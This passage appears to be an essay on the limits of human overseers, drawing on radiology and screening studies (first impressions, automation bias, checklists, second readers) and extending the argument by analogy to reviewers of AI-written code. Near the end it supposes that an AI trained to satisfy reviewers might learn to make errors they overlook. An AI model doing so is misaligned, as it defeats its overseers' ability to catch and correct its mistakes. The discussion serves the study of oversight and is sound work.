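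A longer look doesn't clearly strengthen the first impression. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021), radiologists with unlimited time took about 5.5 seconds to give a first impression, and were not consistently better than those who had half a second. More time does help radiologists find visible tumours when they search properly. The same study cites a d′ of about 1 for a quarter of a second and 1.9 for free viewing in a laboratory. At a false-positive rate of 10%, these values correspond to finding 39% and 73% of cancers.

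These experiments are a weaker objection to the third premise than they first appear, because the radiologists sensed breast cancer, a disease they look for all day. Untrained people do no better than chance at the task, even without a time limit. The 2023 training study also cites evidence that radiologists' first impressions improve with the number of mammograms they read in a year, not with their years of experience. If the sense of abnormality needs regular exposure, it may be absent for errors that hardly anyone sees. Researchers could test this by flashing mammograms with an abnormality that none of the radiologists has seen before.

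### Errors that are rare but familiar

Rare errors are not necessarily unfamiliar, contrary to the fourth premise. A cancer that a good AI fails to mark is rare, but it may look like any other cancer. The British screening readers who missed such cancers with the AI had found many of them without it, so the problem was automation bias rather than a lack of perceptual skill.

An error can also be easy to see but unfamiliar, because no human colleague would make it. Suppose an AI drafts a report that describes a normal gallbladder in a patient who had theirs removed years ago. A radiologist may never have seen this mistake before, but anyone who checks the scan will notice it. Whether the radiologist checks depends on time, instructions and trust in the software.

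Many other misses depend more on the reader's instructions or threshold for reporting a finding than on what the reader can perceive. Whether readers missed the large breast mass depended on their instructions, and the Boston experiment suggests that readers apply a stricter threshold, and so miss more, when a disease is rare.

These examples are a serious objection to the idea that perception is what limits the overseer, but they don't refute the conclusion. Someone who misses a mass because of the instructions will probably still miss it after another thousand scans with the same instructions. The cause does affect the remedy, because a hospital can rewrite instructions much faster than it can retrain its radiologists' perception.

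The knife experiment also suggests that unfamiliarity may not be the overseer's biggest problem. After practice, participants missed 20% of familiar knives and 24% of new ones. Both rates would be too high for an airport that needed screeners to miss no more than 5%.

### What sets the ceiling

"Ceiling" can mean the limit of what the eye can resolve. Practice can't reveal tumours that leave no visible trace on a scan, and others are so faint that looking longer doesn't help. But the argument about feedback doesn't establish where this limit is, and many of the misses that make people worry about overseers were well within it. The gorilla and the breast mass were easy to see for someone who looked for them. The first-impression studies suggest that mammograms contain more information than radiologists normally use.

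"Ceiling" can also mean the best that one reader achieves under given conditions, including the mix of cases, the instructions, the time allowed and the kind of feedback. The argument supports a ceiling in this sense. It explains why qualified radiologists may gain little sensitivity from further years of the same work, though nobody has followed people for long enough on rare and unfamiliar targets to show their performance levelling off. Because this ceiling depends on the conditions, planted cases, varied training and a checklist can all raise it.

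The ceiling may be higher for some people than for others. Waite and colleagues note that radiology programmes choose residents by academic record, references and a short interview, none of which measures perceptual ability. They suggest that residents who start with better visual skills may become better readers, but nobody knows whether the best radiologists began with such skills.

A group of readers can do better than any of its members, so a hospital can exceed the limit of a single reader. *Why we still miss breast cancers* (2026) describes a 41-year-old woman whose mammograms showed a subtle distortion in only one of the two standard views. One reader didn't report it, but the second, working independently, recommended more tests, and a biopsy found an invasive cancer.

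Adding people who do the same job in the same way has limited value because they tend to miss the same things. Hults and colleagues suggest having scans reviewed by people with different expectations or goals, for whom the unexpected object would be part of the task. The breast-mass experiment gives a rough idea of the potential benefit. Of the radiologists marking nodules, 66% missed the mass, so two of them would both miss it 44% of the time even if their misses were independent. Only 3% of the radiologists with a checklist missed it. One colleague with a different task could therefore help more than several with the same one, provided that someone thinks to assign the right task.

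Groups have a ceiling too, because a checklist covers only what its writer thought of, and a planted case can only reproduce an error that someone has found. If no member of the group looks for a certain kind of error, adding members won't help much. The argument about individual practice doesn't establish how high this ceiling is, and the experiments on radiologists don't measure it for errors that nobody anticipated.

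### From scans to other work done by AI

The argument could apply to people who check other work by AI, such as computer code, research summaries or records of what a software agent has done, but only by analogy. The experiments on transfer and first impressions tested people looking at pictures, and none involved checking a program or an argument.

The premise about feedback probably applies most widely, because it depends on how often errors occur and are discovered, not on eyesight. If a system makes a serious mistake once in 100,000 tasks and nobody discovers it, a reviewer can't learn from it, whatever the task. But code reviewers can sometimes get feedback that radiologists can't, by running the program and seeing whether it fails.

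The premise about transfer is weaker. Someone who understands what a program is meant to do can work out that a line is wrong without having seen that mistake before, but reasoning can't help a person notice a nodule they never looked at. On the other hand, tumours don't adapt to the radiologist looking for them, while an AI system trained to satisfy its reviewers might learn to make the kinds of mistakes they tend to overlook. Overseeing a system that had learned this would be harder than any task in these experiments.

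A version of the knife experiment could test the analogy. Researchers would train reviewers on a few common kinds of bug in AI-written code, with feedback after each program, and then introduce a different kind without warning. They could compare these reviewers with a second group trained on many kinds of bug, and a third that had a checklist and a colleague running tests but no extra practice.
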